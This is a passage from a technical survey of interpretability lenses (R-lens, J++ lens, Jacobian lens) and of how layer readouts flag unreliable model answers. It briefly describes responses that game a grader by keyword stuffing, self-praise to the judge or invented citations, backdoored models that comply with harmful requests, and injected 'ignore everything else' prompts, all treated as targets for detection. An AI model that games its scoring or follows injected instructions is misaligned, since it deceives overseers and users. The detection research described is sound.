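2. Treat the curved part of each activation function as a constant. A common function is SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) is a number between 0 and 1. The rule holds σ(z) fixed, so the slope is simply σ(z).
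3. When a feedforward network multiplies two paths together, halve the derivative through each path.

The second rule prevents the kind of sign error shown in the h² − 3 example. At z = −2, σ(z) is about 0.119, so SiLU(z) is −0.238. Multiplying z by the ordinary slope, −0.091, gives +0.182, which has the wrong sign. Multiplying z by the modified slope, 0.119, gives the correct value of −0.238.

The third rule prevents double counting by halving the derivatives of a product. The product a × b has derivatives b and a, so without the halving, multiplying each derivative by its input and adding the results would give 2ab instead of ab.

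These rules do not remove every error. If the network computes h² as h × h, the third rule reduces the score at h = 1 from 2 to 1, which is the correct value of h². But the score omits the constant −3, so it still favours "Yes". The R-lens also leaves attention unchanged, so saturated attention weights remain a problem.

Another drawback of the R-lens is that its matrix, unlike an ordinary Jacobian, does not predict the result of a small intervention, because the actual network's normalization and activation functions would change in response. The matrix is better suited to dividing up credit for an output.

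The R-lens's developers compared the lenses on five sets of prompts, which covered two-step facts, foreign-language questions, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, misspelled words and rhyming couplets. They counted how often the relevant concept ranked in each lens's top ten, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest ordinary model or in the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feedforward networks. It did better in all the other models, and its advantage grew with model size. The largest gain was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

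A few examples show how much earlier some concepts appeared:

| Token being read | Concept | First layer with the R-lens | First layer with the Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi", in a question about the capital of its country of origin | Japan | 2 | 14 |
| "Jordan", in a question about the athlete's sport | basketball | 4 | 20 |
| "aganst", a misspelling | against | 4 | Never |

These cases are illustrations, so they don't show the typical gain. An early appearance also doesn't prove that the model uses the concept. "Japan" may appear at "sushi" because the words are associated, before the model has started to answer the question.

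An intervention on 30 two-step questions provides stronger evidence. The developers removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the states at the prompt's second-to-last token, and sampled eight answers per question before and after. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens's direction reduced accuracy much more than removing either of the other lenses' directions. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the developers intervened only in the first half of the layers. The larger loss makes it less likely that the R-lens merely finds irrelevant associations, although it could arise partly because the R-lens's direction overlaps more with other useful information.

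The developers also trained probes to distinguish ten concepts of the same kind, such as ten famous athletes, and looked for the earliest layer where the probes were at least 99 per cent accurate. Concepts appeared closer to that layer in the R-lens than in the Jacobian lens. Landmarks appeared in the R-lens even before the probes reached that accuracy. Since the R-lens applies a fixed matrix to the state, it can't add information about a particular prompt. The early readings more likely mean that 99 per cent is a strict standard for the probes.

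These results suggest that at least some of the Jacobian lens's early failures come from the method rather than from an absence of concepts. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, replacing the Jacobian lens with the R-lens also raised the success rate on unstated concepts, which provides some outside support. *U-Space* tests the R-lens on a different task, detecting uncertainty.

### The J++ lens

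Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined the R-lens with a way of discarding noisy positions. Lindsey is also one of the researchers behind the original Jacobian lens. Their J++ lens is still one matrix per layer, so reading a state takes no more work than before. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe how to fit it:

1. Group the model's states at each layer into eight clusters of similar states.
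2. Average the Jacobians separately within each cluster, using the R-lens's backward pass.
3. Learn one weight for each cluster and add up the weighted matrices.

The resulting matrix is

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

where J_i is the average for cluster i and w_i is its learned weight. The weights can be negative. Their training uses questions with a known intermediate step, such as one that asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood. The lens should show "heart", so training favours clusters that help it do so. In practice, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the weights mostly discard clusters that produce poor readings.

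A final step filters out spurious tokens. This can make a list of top tokens much easier to read, but it doesn't help with a fixed label set, because removing a comma from the list doesn't change whether "Yes" scores higher than "No". Any benefit for a label readout must come from the new backward pass or the cluster weights.

The J++ lens has learned weights, so it is no longer a training-free readout. It needs only 256 weights for a model with 32 layers, while a tuned lens for a stream of 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million parameters per layer. With so few weights, the J++ lens has little room to memorize its training questions. But it depends on labelled examples, and someone must decide what it should show.

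When the ordinary Jacobian lens shows "heart", that is evidence that average derivatives can reveal an intermediate concept, because the lens was never trained to find such concepts. If the J++ lens shows "heart" on a similar question, that may be partly because training selected matrices that do so. The J++ lens therefore needs to be tested on new questions, and preferably on new kinds of task.

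The weights also weaken the causal interpretation. Suppose the average effect on a margin is +1 in one cluster and −1 in another. Weights of 1 and −0.5 give a combined effect of 1.5, which is larger than the average in either cluster, so no mixture of the two clusters could produce it. The combined matrix may produce better readings, but it no longer represents an average effect over contexts.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. The publication describes its contents as preliminary, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

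Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J++ lens to search for backdoors. When they read the differences between the original and backdoored models' weights, the lens ranked the target words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and higher than the Jacobian lens did in 11. It placed at least one target word in its top ten in 11 settings. The questions used to train the lens's cluster weights were unrelated to backdoors, so these results are good evidence that the cluster weights did more than fit their training task.

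When the researchers instead read the average difference between the two models' states on ordinary text, both lenses improved the readings for backdoors that triggered a fixed reply or a particular topic, but not for one that made the model comply with harmful requests. If the backdoored model behaved like the original on ordinary text, the J++ lens could not recover the missing signal.

This comparison does not show which repair made the difference, because the two lenses used different backward passes, different ways of combining positions, and different amounts of text (300 passages for the Jacobian lens and 64 for the J++ lens). Testing the R-lens alone and then adding the clusters would separate these effects.

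### Using a lens on another version of the model

Fitting a full lens takes thousands of backward passes per text, so reusing one after further training has changed the model would save computation. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a web tool for inspecting models' internal states during a chat, advises against this. It hides lenses for which only the base model is available, because using them on an instruction-tuned version "would invalidate the fitted lens".

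Further training can change the states, the later layers and the output step. If c is the new version, or checkpoint, the transferred readout is

softmax(W_c norm_c(J_base h_c))

The state h_c and the output step come from the new checkpoint, but J_base still describes the old model's later layers and converts states into the old model's output format. Combining them may therefore give a poor readout even if the new model works well.

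*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found that the output step could make a very large difference. Dalton applied a lens fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B to three later checkpoints: one after training on example answers (SFT), one after training on preferred answers (DPO), and the final model after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In written solutions to addition problems, Dalton used the lens at two points in steps such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", just before the carried digit and just before the result.

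For each of 30 such steps, Dalton converted the lens's output into words twice, once with the checkpoint's own output step and once with the base model's. The table gives the median rank of the correct next number at layer 23:

| Point being read | Output step | SFT | DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the carried digit | Checkpoint's own | 1,136 | 33,643 | 49,591 |
| Before the carried digit | Base model's | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
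| Before the result | Checkpoint's own | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Before the result | Base model's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the final model's state was read through the base model's output step, the correct digit usually ranked first or second. Reading the same state with the same lens matrix but the final model's own output step could wrongly suggest that the state contained no usable information about the carried digit.

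The problem doesn't affect every position equally. A check of only the positions before the sum's final digit would have found almost nothing wrong. This may help explain why Belrose and colleagues had more success transferring a tuned lens to a chat model, since they measured its average performance over whole conversations.

Dalton chose steps that strongly influenced the rest of the solution, so the figures may not be typical. Dalton also did not fit a new lens for each checkpoint. The study therefore shows that the base lens works better with the base output step, but not whether either reading matches the one from a properly fitted lens.

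Keeping the base lens can still be useful for comparing checkpoints. Dalton used the base output step throughout so that changes in the readings would come from the states rather than from a different translation into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues and Donnelly and colleagues also used base-model lenses to study fine-tuned models. In each case, the readings describe the new model in the base model's terms.

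For a small label set, refitting takes so few backward passes that there is usually little reason to risk using a transferred lens. If the refitted and transferred lenses often give different labels, the transferred lens is not a safe substitute on that checkpoint.

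## Flagging unreliable answers with direct readouts

A direct readout can help detect errors even if it misrepresents what a layer contains. Its readings only have to differ systematically between right and wrong answers, so that a small classifier can learn the difference from examples. The model's final probabilities can also help detect errors, and reading them takes no extra computation, so reading the earlier layers is worthwhile only if it detects errors better than the final probabilities do.

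### What a fair test requires

Testing a detector requires a definition of error that doesn't depend on the detector. An answer may count as wrong if it differs from an answer key, if rewording the question changes it, or if tampering with the prompt spoiled it.

The test questions must also differ from those used to train the detector. Splitting questions at random may leave near-copies in both the training and test sets, so holding out whole subjects or templates is safer.

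Researchers should choose the layers before they look at the test results. Suppose a readout with no predictive value is tried at 32 layers on 50 right and 50 wrong answers. At any one layer, luck typically moves the AUROC about 0.06 from 0.5. If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 0.62. Neighbouring layers give similar readings, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still make noise look like a weak signal.

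Finally, the test should compare the readout with two other detectors. Comparing it with the model's final-layer confidence shows whether the earlier layers add anything. Comparing it with a probe trained on the hidden states shows how much information the readout loses by going through the output matrix.

The reliability of a detector's flags also depends on how common errors are. Suppose 10 per cent of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector flags 70 per cent of the wrong answers and 20 per cent of the right ones. It flags 70 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so only 28 per cent of its 250 flags are correct. The flags still have some use, because only 30 of the 750 unflagged answers, or 4 per cent, are wrong. If only 2 per cent of the answers were wrong, 14 of 210 flags, or 7 per cent, would be correct, although the AUROC would be 0.75 in both cases.

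Accuracy can mislead in the same way as raw agreement. If 100 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, this detector classifies 790 correctly, while a detector that never flagged an answer would classify 900 correctly.

### Noticing an error and predicting a failure

A model's internal states can show clearly that something is wrong with a prompt without showing whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested for these two signals separately, using arithmetic problems that take two to four steps. They put a wrong intermediate result into the model's earlier replies, such as a number that was one too high or ten times too large, and paired each corrupted problem with a correct version. They trained linear probes on the internal states of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, running one of the models both with and without extended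 reasoning.

At the best layer, the probes distinguished corrupted from clean problems with an AUROC of about 0.98 to 0.997. Choosing the best layer barely inflated these scores, which changed by at most 0.003 when the researchers held out entire problems and chose the layer again. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of error also detected the fifth, with an AUROC above 0.91 in every case.

The second test used only the corrupted problems. A wrong answer counted as a failure only if the model had solved the clean version of the problem. The same probes predicted failures no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53.

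These results are compatible, because a probe that scores every corrupted problem near 1 gives little basis for ranking one above another. Goel and colleagues trained the probes to recognize corruption, so a probe trained on failures might do better. Failures were also fairly rare, because the standard models solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the clean problems.

It is also unclear how much of the arithmetic the probes detect. For states at the last token, the AUROC was 0.5 before the first layer and about 0.9 after it. One layer can hardly check a calculation, so unusual combinations of numbers may account for much of the signal.

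Final-layer confidence did no better at predicting failures. In the two Llama models, an uncertainty score based on the probabilities of the generated tokens had an AUROC of about 0.41, so the models were slightly more confident when the inserted error had made their answer wrong.

When the model was made to redo the corrupted step, the probe fired on 32 to 39 per cent of the problems instead of 96 to 100 per cent, but accuracy didn't improve to match. These are trained probes, not direct readouts, but a warning sign from a lens is also different from a wrong answer. For example, a conflict between "Yes" and "No" in the middle layers may reflect a confusing prompt that the model goes on to handle correctly.

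### Warning signs in a sequence of readings

Reading a label set at every layer gives a margin for each layer. The simplest warning sign that an answer may be unreliable is a small margin at the final layer, which can be checked without reading the earlier layers. The other signs are a change in the top-scoring label at a late layer and disagreement between layers.

Beigelman and Freiman (2026), in *LogitDynamics*, give definitions that also suit a small label set. The switch rate is the share of steps between neighbouring readings at which the winner changes. The commitment depth is the point from which the final winner stays in front, on a scale from 0 (the first reading) to 1 (the last). A third measure is the share of readings won by the most frequent winner. Two invented questions with six readings each show how they work:

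| Winners, from the first reading to the last | Switch rate | Commitment depth | Share of the most frequent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| No, No, Yes, No, Yes, Yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

The model answers "Yes" both times, but the second answer looks less reliable. A lens that keeps predicting the same label, as MedGemma's did, would have a switch rate of zero and look stable.

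Entropy measures how widely a reading spreads its probability:

H = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y)

Entropy (H) is 0.69 when two labels have probabilities of 0.5 each, and 0.20 when they have 0.95 and 0.05. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a detector of unreliable answers from entropy alone. They apply the logit lens to the attention output, feedforward output and residual stream at every layer, and record the entropy of each resulting distribution over the whole vocabulary. A 32-layer model gives 96 numbers per answer, far fewer than the 4,096 in a single hidden state. They report that the three series of entropies provide complementary evidence. Entropy doesn't depend on which token is most likely, so the detector cannot distinguish a confident "Yes" from a confident "No".

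Some evidence suggests that a late change in the top prediction reflects a difficult question. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports the layer at which Pythia 12B's top prediction stopped changing on 11 multiple-choice tasks. With the tuned lens, questions whose predictions settled at later layers also tended to be ones whose answers had settled later in the model's training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the plain logit lens, the correlation was negative on two tasks. The experiment didn't test whether late settling predicts wrong answers, and a model can still answer a difficult question correctly.

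### Predicting wrong answers to factual questions

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested lens features on six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using short-answer trivia questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. GPT-4o judged trivia answers that didn't exactly match an accepted one.

At each layer, the researchers recorded the entropy of the logit lens's predicted distribution, the rank and negative log-probability of the token the model eventually generated, and whether that token was among the most probable. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from these features whether the answer was right. They tested it on unseen questions, though from the same datasets.

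The study's headline figure is that intermediate activations predict correctness with about 75 per cent accuracy. That figure refers to classifiers trained directly on the hidden state at the first answer token, which don't use a lens. Averaged over the six models, the results were as follows:

| Detector | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU accuracy | MMLU AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common outcome | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
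| Asking the model how confident it is in its answer | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Logit lens features from all layers | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

An accuracy of about 75 per cent is about 12 points better than always guessing the more common outcome. The lens features and the hidden states give similar accuracy, but the lens features give a much higher AUROC.

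That lead may be overstated. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, the hidden-state classifier has an accuracy of 0.672 but an AUROC of only 0.576. On a test set with this balance of right and wrong answers, even a classifier that output only "right" or "wrong" with the same accuracy would have an AUROC of at least 0.63. The comparison is also uneven, because the lens features come from all layers and the hidden state from one.

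Liu and colleagues compared the earlier layers with the last one. In every model, entropy and negative log-probability at the last layer were the most important individual features, but a classifier that used all the layers except the last had a higher AUROC than one that used only the last. This is the best evidence in the study that a sequence of direct readings adds information beyond final-layer confidence.

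The benefit of using lens features is less certain. Lens features from very early layers also predicted correctness, sometimes about as well as those from late layers. At an early layer, a token's rank depends partly on how common the token is. On MMLU, where the answer is a letter, the features may only reveal which letter the model chose. If a model picks "A" too often, a classifier can learn to rate "A" answers as less reliable without any evidence about how the model reached them. Giving the final-layer classifier the chosen answer as an extra input would test this.

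Correcting the readings with a tuned lens didn't help. In the three Llama models with available tuned lenses, AUROC was slightly lower with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on both datasets. The correction matters for translating a state into words, but a classifier can learn to use distorted readings if the distortion is consistent.

The researchers also measured how far each feedforward step changed the logit lens's distribution, on the theory that larger changes mean the model is drawing more on stored facts. This feature predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56 on MMLU. A detector that works on free-form answers may therefore fail on multiple-choice questions, where the model answers with one of a few letters.

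### True and false statements

*Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (Lee and Yoshinaga, 2026; not peer reviewed) comes closest to the yes/no setting. Lee and Yoshinaga asked six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. At each layer, they applied the logit lens and averaged the scores for the different spellings of each of six words: "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". A small neural network took the six scores from every layer up to a chosen depth and predicted whether the statement was true. The 6,084 statements covered six subjects, and they always tested the network on a subject left out of its training.

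| Model | Model's own answers | Probe on hidden states | Six scores per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.8% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.9% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.9% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

The six scores work almost as well as the full hidden state, which shows that the output matrix captures most of what the probe uses for this task. The last layer included varies by model, and Lee and Yoshinaga don't explain how they chose it.

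The network predicts whether a statement is true, so detecting the model's errors takes another step, such as flagging every answer the network disagrees with. Because there are only two labels, exactly one of them is right whenever the network and the model disagree. In Llama-3.1-8B, the network's 0.7-point lead in accuracy over the model therefore equals the share of answers flagged correctly minus the share flagged wrongly. If the network flagged 10 per cent of all answers, about 54 per cent of the flags would be correct. That would be useful if only a tenth of the answers were wrong, but the study doesn't report how often the network and the model disagree.

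It also does not compare the network with a threshold on the model's final margin. This matters because "True" and similar words rose earlier than their opposites whether or not the statement was true. If a model favours "True" too much, requiring a larger margin before accepting that answer could remove many errors. Much of the improvement for the smallest Llama model, whose own answers were barely better than chance, may come from such a shift in the threshold.

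The readings in Llama-3.2-3B fit the expected warning signs. When the model was right, the winning words quickly moved ahead of their opposites in rank, but when it was wrong, the opposites stayed closer and their ranks varied more from case to case.

### What the earlier layers add in image classifiers

The clearest comparison with final-layer confidence comes from image classification. Beigelman and Freiman used a vision transformer, which processes image patches much as a language model processes tokens. They trained a separate output layer for each of the last few layers to predict the correct class, so their readings are closer to probes than to a logit lens. A linear classifier then combined the leading classes' scores at each layer with measures such as the switch rate.

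They graded detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of errors that get flagged. The area summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, this area depends on how common errors are, and its chance level equals the error rate.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.203 | 0.069 | 0.445 |
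| Final-layer margin | 0.547 | 0.420 | 0.673 |
| Classifier on the top final-layer scores | 0.610 | 0.416 | 0.728 |
| Probe on a hidden state | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.574 |
| Scores and stability measures from several layers | 0.646 | 0.443 | 0.723 |

The last row beats the best final-layer detector by 0.036 on ImageNet and 0.023 on CIFAR-100, but loses by 0.005 on Places365. Most of the detectable signal was therefore already in the final scores. The CIFAR-100 result is uncertain because the model misclassified only 691 of the 10,000 images, and the researchers had to divide these between training and testing.

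The stability measures contributed even less. Adding them lowered the result by 0.011 on average when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and raised it by 0.016 when the datasets differed, which is when a detector is most likely to fail. Most of the benefit of reading several layers therefore came from the scores themselves.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the small gain. They asked three models that accept images whether a picture contained a certain object, and trained probes to recover other facts about the picture. The probes recovered roughly as much about the object in question from the top final-layer scores as from an equal number of tuned-lens readings across the layers. The earlier readings revealed more about background objects, which have little bearing on the answer. The final scores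 for "Yes" and "No" alone held information about how much noise had been added to the image, a common cause of wrong answers. The study didn't test error detection, so this explanation is a conjecture.

### When earlier layers are more accurate

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) is a major source of the hope that earlier layers could correct the last one. The researchers gave 11 models solved examples with systematically wrong labels, such as "negative" for every positive review, and then asked for the label of a new case. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, removing every layer after the 16th raised average accuracy over 14 tasks from 37.4 to 47.7 per cent. With correctly labelled examples, removing those layers lowered accuracy only from 65.5 to 64.0 per cent.

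They called this overthinking and traced much of it to later-layer attention heads that copy labels from the examples. Removing only the later attention heads from GPT-J raised accuracy to 47.6 per cent, while removing only the later feedforward networks raised it to 38.0 per cent.

The effect was much smaller in some models. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, removing the later layers raised accuracy from 45.2 to 46.1 per cent, a gain smaller than the standard error of either figure. The accuracy measure corrected for bias by comparing each label's probability with its median over the whole dataset, which isn't possible for a single question. The finding also depends on misleading examples. An ordinary question may come with no false labels to copy, so a disagreement between layer 16 and the last layer is weaker evidence that the final answer is wrong.

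"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also uses intermediate predictions to look for tampered prompts. The tampered prompts were multiple-choice questions with an added instruction telling Pythia 12B to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, the paper records the log-probability of every answer option at every layer. It then uses two standard outlier detectors, fitted only on normal prompts, to find unusual sequences of these values.

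On five of nine tasks, the better of the two tuned-lens detectors had an AUROC of 1.00 after rounding. On the other four, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. The same method with the logit lens was less accurate on most tasks. But a simpler detector, which measured how unusual the hidden state at the middle layer was, matched or beat the tuned lens on all but one task. The detectors were identifying an attack, which is closer to noticing a corrupted problem than to predicting a failure. On a set of easy science questions, the attack lowered accuracy from 73 to 32 per cent, yet the AUROC was only 0.73.

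Another line of work tries to correct answers by contrasting layers. DoLa, a decoding method first tested on the original Llama models, favours tokens whose probability has grown most since an earlier layer. At each step, it picks the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final one, and discards tokens that are too improbable. For two labels that both survive this filter,

contrast margin = final margin − earlier margin

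If "Yes" leads "No" by 1.0 at the earlier layer and by 0.4 at the final layer, DoLa subtracts the earlier margin from the final one, gets −0.6, and outputs "No". This helps if the later layers add mainly correct information. If the earlier margin is a fixed bias, the subtraction only corrects for that bias.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised accuracy from 26 to 32 per cent in the original Llama 7B and from 23 to 26 per cent in Pythia 6.9B. It made no difference in five models and lowered accuracy in three, including Qwen 2 72B, which fell from 44 to 39 per cent. The researchers chose the best settings for each model using these same accuracy scores, which should have favoured DoLa. On a second test, accuracy rose by 5 points in the original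 Llama 7B, fell by 3 points in Pythia and changed by at most 1 point in most other models.

Da Silva and colleagues found that right and wrong answers gain probability at the same layer. Before that layer both have very low probabilities, so an earlier reading provides little basis for choosing between them. *TRACE* (2026) uses the readings from all layers. It adds each candidate answer to the prompt in turn, scores the answer's tokens at every layer with the model's own output matrix, and adjusts for the answer's length. It can therefore compare answers that span several tokens, but it needs one run of the model per candidate. If the candidates all gain probability at the same layer, the additional early readings may still contribute little.

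## Whether gradient-based readouts can flag unreliable answers

Readings of earlier layers from the logit lens or trained output layers usually flag unreliable answers only slightly better than the model's final confidence does. Gradient-based readouts might add more, because they can show a concept that influences later text without being the next word. Several 2026 preprints test this with the Jacobian lens and report mostly modest gains over output confidence, but they rarely check whether a simpler readout of the same states would do as well.

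### Doubt, competing answers and suppressed facts

A model's output probabilities cover only the next token. If a reply starts with "The answer is", the model can assign "The" a probability near 1 even when no answer is much more likely than the others. The Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions, so it may show this uncertainty earlier.

*U-Space* found signs of this using pairs of prompts that differed in a single detail. In one pair, a tag gives a kitten's weight as 9 kilograms in the first prompt and a more plausible 4 kilograms in the second. The paper averaged the difference between Qwen3.5-27B's states on the two prompts over twelve such pairs, then decoded the result with the Jacobian lens. The top two words were "dubious" and "suspicious", although the prompts contained no words of that kind. Random directions gave only fragments of words and code.

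A readout may also show an answer that the model has computed but does not give. Davide and Collovà found the true answer in the lens's readings for 25 of Minerva's 29 errors, and *Silent Dissent* found that models still represented their original reasoning after adopting their peers' answers. But a warning system would have to work without the true answer, so it could detect only that another answer was competing. Competing answers can also appear when the model is right, and if they are nearly as common then as when it is wrong, such warnings are hardly better than flagging answers at random.

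### Errors that look consistent

In the terms of *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, what a state is disposed to express does not directly depend on what is true. If a model has learned from a bad source that Lake Huron is larger than Lake Superior, the states that encode the comparison will push it towards the wrong answer. The readout may then show a large margin, the same leading answer throughout and no words of doubt. A readout can flag an error only if the model has information that conflicts with its answer or represents its own lack of information.

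The readout can also add less information in later layers, where Barez and colleagues note that the lens's directions collapse towards the model's output. At the last layer, the lens returns the output itself, so a detector based on the lens's label margin has exactly the same AUROC as one based on the model's final margin.

The Jacobian lens applies a fixed formula to the hidden state, so in principle a flexible enough probe on the same state could learn to compute the same score. The lens still has practical advantages, because it needs no labelled answers and its score may carry over better to new kinds of questions. A local gradient differs from the lens because it also depends on what the later layers computed on the particular prompt.

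### How each signal could fail

A small label margin in the middle layers could mean that the state pushes almost equally towards both answers, or that it encodes only the wording of the question. In the second case, the margin is small whether or not the model later gives the right answer. The lens also drops the constant term of the linear approximation, so the model may be undecided at a margin other than zero.

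Gradient size makes sense only in combination with the margin. Let m be the final label margin on one prompt and g its gradient at h_ℓ. To first order, the smallest change to the state that brings the margin to zero has length

|m| / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the margin is 1.5 and the gradient has length 3, the state must move by 0.5. If the gradient has length 30, a move of 0.05 is enough. The second answer is more fragile, although the model is equally confident in both.

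This signal requires a gradient computed separately for each prompt. The Jacobian lens cannot provide one because it uses the same matrix for every prompt. The signal fails when the output has levelled off, because the gradient is then close to zero and the formula gives a very large distance even if a moderate change would reverse the answer. Using the gradient of a probability instead would partly duplicate the information in the model's confidence.

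The answer may change across layers as part of normal reasoning. On a question about the colour of Mars, the lens should show "Mars" before "red". The linear approximation also gets more accurate closer to the output, which changes the margin on every prompt. A useful detector would have to find changes that are unusual for that kind of question at that depth.

Disagreement with the logit lens also depends heavily on depth. At any one layer, it is most likely when the direct margin is small, so the margin alone may provide the same warning. The signal is still worth testing because *Silent Dissent* found that the two lenses diverged in Gemma only when the model gave in. But that is one model, and the study did not measure how well the divergence predicts errors.

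Words of uncertainty are the easiest sign to interpret, but a question about a disputed will could make "doubtful" appear in the readout just because of its subject. The choice of words to look for also matters a great deal, as Donnelly and colleagues found for evaluation awareness. And because the lens shows single tokens, a word may be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo", which could be the start of "photoperiodism" or another word.

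### Directions for uncertainty

*U-Space* builds a detector from words of uncertainty. It uses two published lists, with 61 words that express uncertainty and 348 that express certainty, and sorts them into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The method then has five steps:

1. Find each word's direction in the Jacobian lens and rescale it to length 1.
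2. In each category, average the directions of the uncertainty words and subtract the average for the certainty words.
3. Adjust the four resulting directions so that they are perpendicular to each other.
4. Measure how far the model's state points along each direction. This gives four numbers.
5. Rescale the four numbers so that their squares add up to 1, and combine them into one score.

If a_c is the rescaled number for category c, the score is

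A = √(Σ_c log²(1 + e^(2a_c)))

When all four numbers are 0.5, A is 2.63, and when all four are −0.5, it is 0.63. The formula prevents a negative number in one category from cancelling a positive one in another. However, the rescaling discards the strength of the signal, so a state that barely points towards uncertainty can score as high as one that points there strongly.

*U-Space* calculates A once, at the marker that ends the model's written reasoning. It then multiplies A by the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions during that reasoning. Neither quantity requires answers labelled right or wrong.

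The tests covered three reasoning models with 1,000 questions from each of four sets: MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA (exam questions), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and TriviaQA. Wrong answers tended to follow longer reasoning, so simply counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.686. To find out what the detectors added to this, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups of similar length, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results:

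| Score | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reasoning | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Average output entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Feature-Gaps (trained on labelled data) | 0.662 | 0.635 | 0.602 |
| Lens score A alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Lens score × entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

On its own, the lens score clearly beats entropy only in Magistral, and it loses to entropy in Qwen. Combining the two beats entropy alone by 0.02 to 0.06 and beats every other baseline, including methods that sample ten answers, so the lens score adds information beyond output confidence.

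It is less clear that the Jacobian lens is responsible for the result. None of the 12 baselines is a logit-lens version of the score, which would use the same words and formula but replace J_ℓ with the identity. The researchers also do not multiply the output of the trained detector, Feature-Gaps, by entropy, so they compare a combination of two signals with single signals. Feature-Gaps learns a direction from contrasts between honest and dishonest states, and an ordinary probe trained to predict right and wrong answers might do better or worse.

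The results without length matching also matter, because anyone running a detector can use length too. In those results, combining the lens score with entropy gives an average AUROC of 0.711, almost the same as the lens score alone. In Magistral, the combination (0.657) does worse than counting tokens (0.678).

The score carries information beyond the uncertainty words in the reasoning text. In Gemma, 77 per cent of the reasoning texts contained none of these words, and on those texts the combination had an AUROC of 0.686, about the same as on all texts. Counting the words gave a length-matched AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59 across the three models.

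The researchers fixed the layer in advance, at two-thirds of the model's depth. When they later tried every layer, the lens score's AUROC varied substantially and was highest in the middle-to-late layers. They also replaced the Jacobian lens with the R-lens in Qwen3.5, using lenses fitted on the same data. The R-lens had revealed other concepts at earlier layers, but here the two lenses had similar AUROC across layers, and the R-lens did not improve the early ones. Those layers may not represent uncertainty in a form that these words can capture. Both checks used only one of the three sets of generated answers, so small differences between layers could be noise.

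In a side experiment, the researchers used the same method to detect responses that gamed their scoring rule, for example by stuffing in keywords or praising themselves to the judge. They took the words for the detector from the lens's own readings of such responses, which included "joke", "bizarre" and "supposedly". The detector reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on new examples, but it worked worst on cheats that read like ordinary text, such as plausible invented citations. An uncertainty detector could similarly miss wrong answers that read like normal ones.

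### How hard one must push to change the answer

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measure fragility directly. They take the token that the Jacobian lens most often ranks first across the last ten layers, just before the model answers. They push the states in all ten layers along or against that token's direction, in steps of 1 per cent of the state's length. The score is the smallest push that changes the answer's meaning, capped at 50 per cent.

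If the push acted on one layer and the later computation were linear, the required fraction would be

|m| / (‖h_ℓ‖ × |g · v|)

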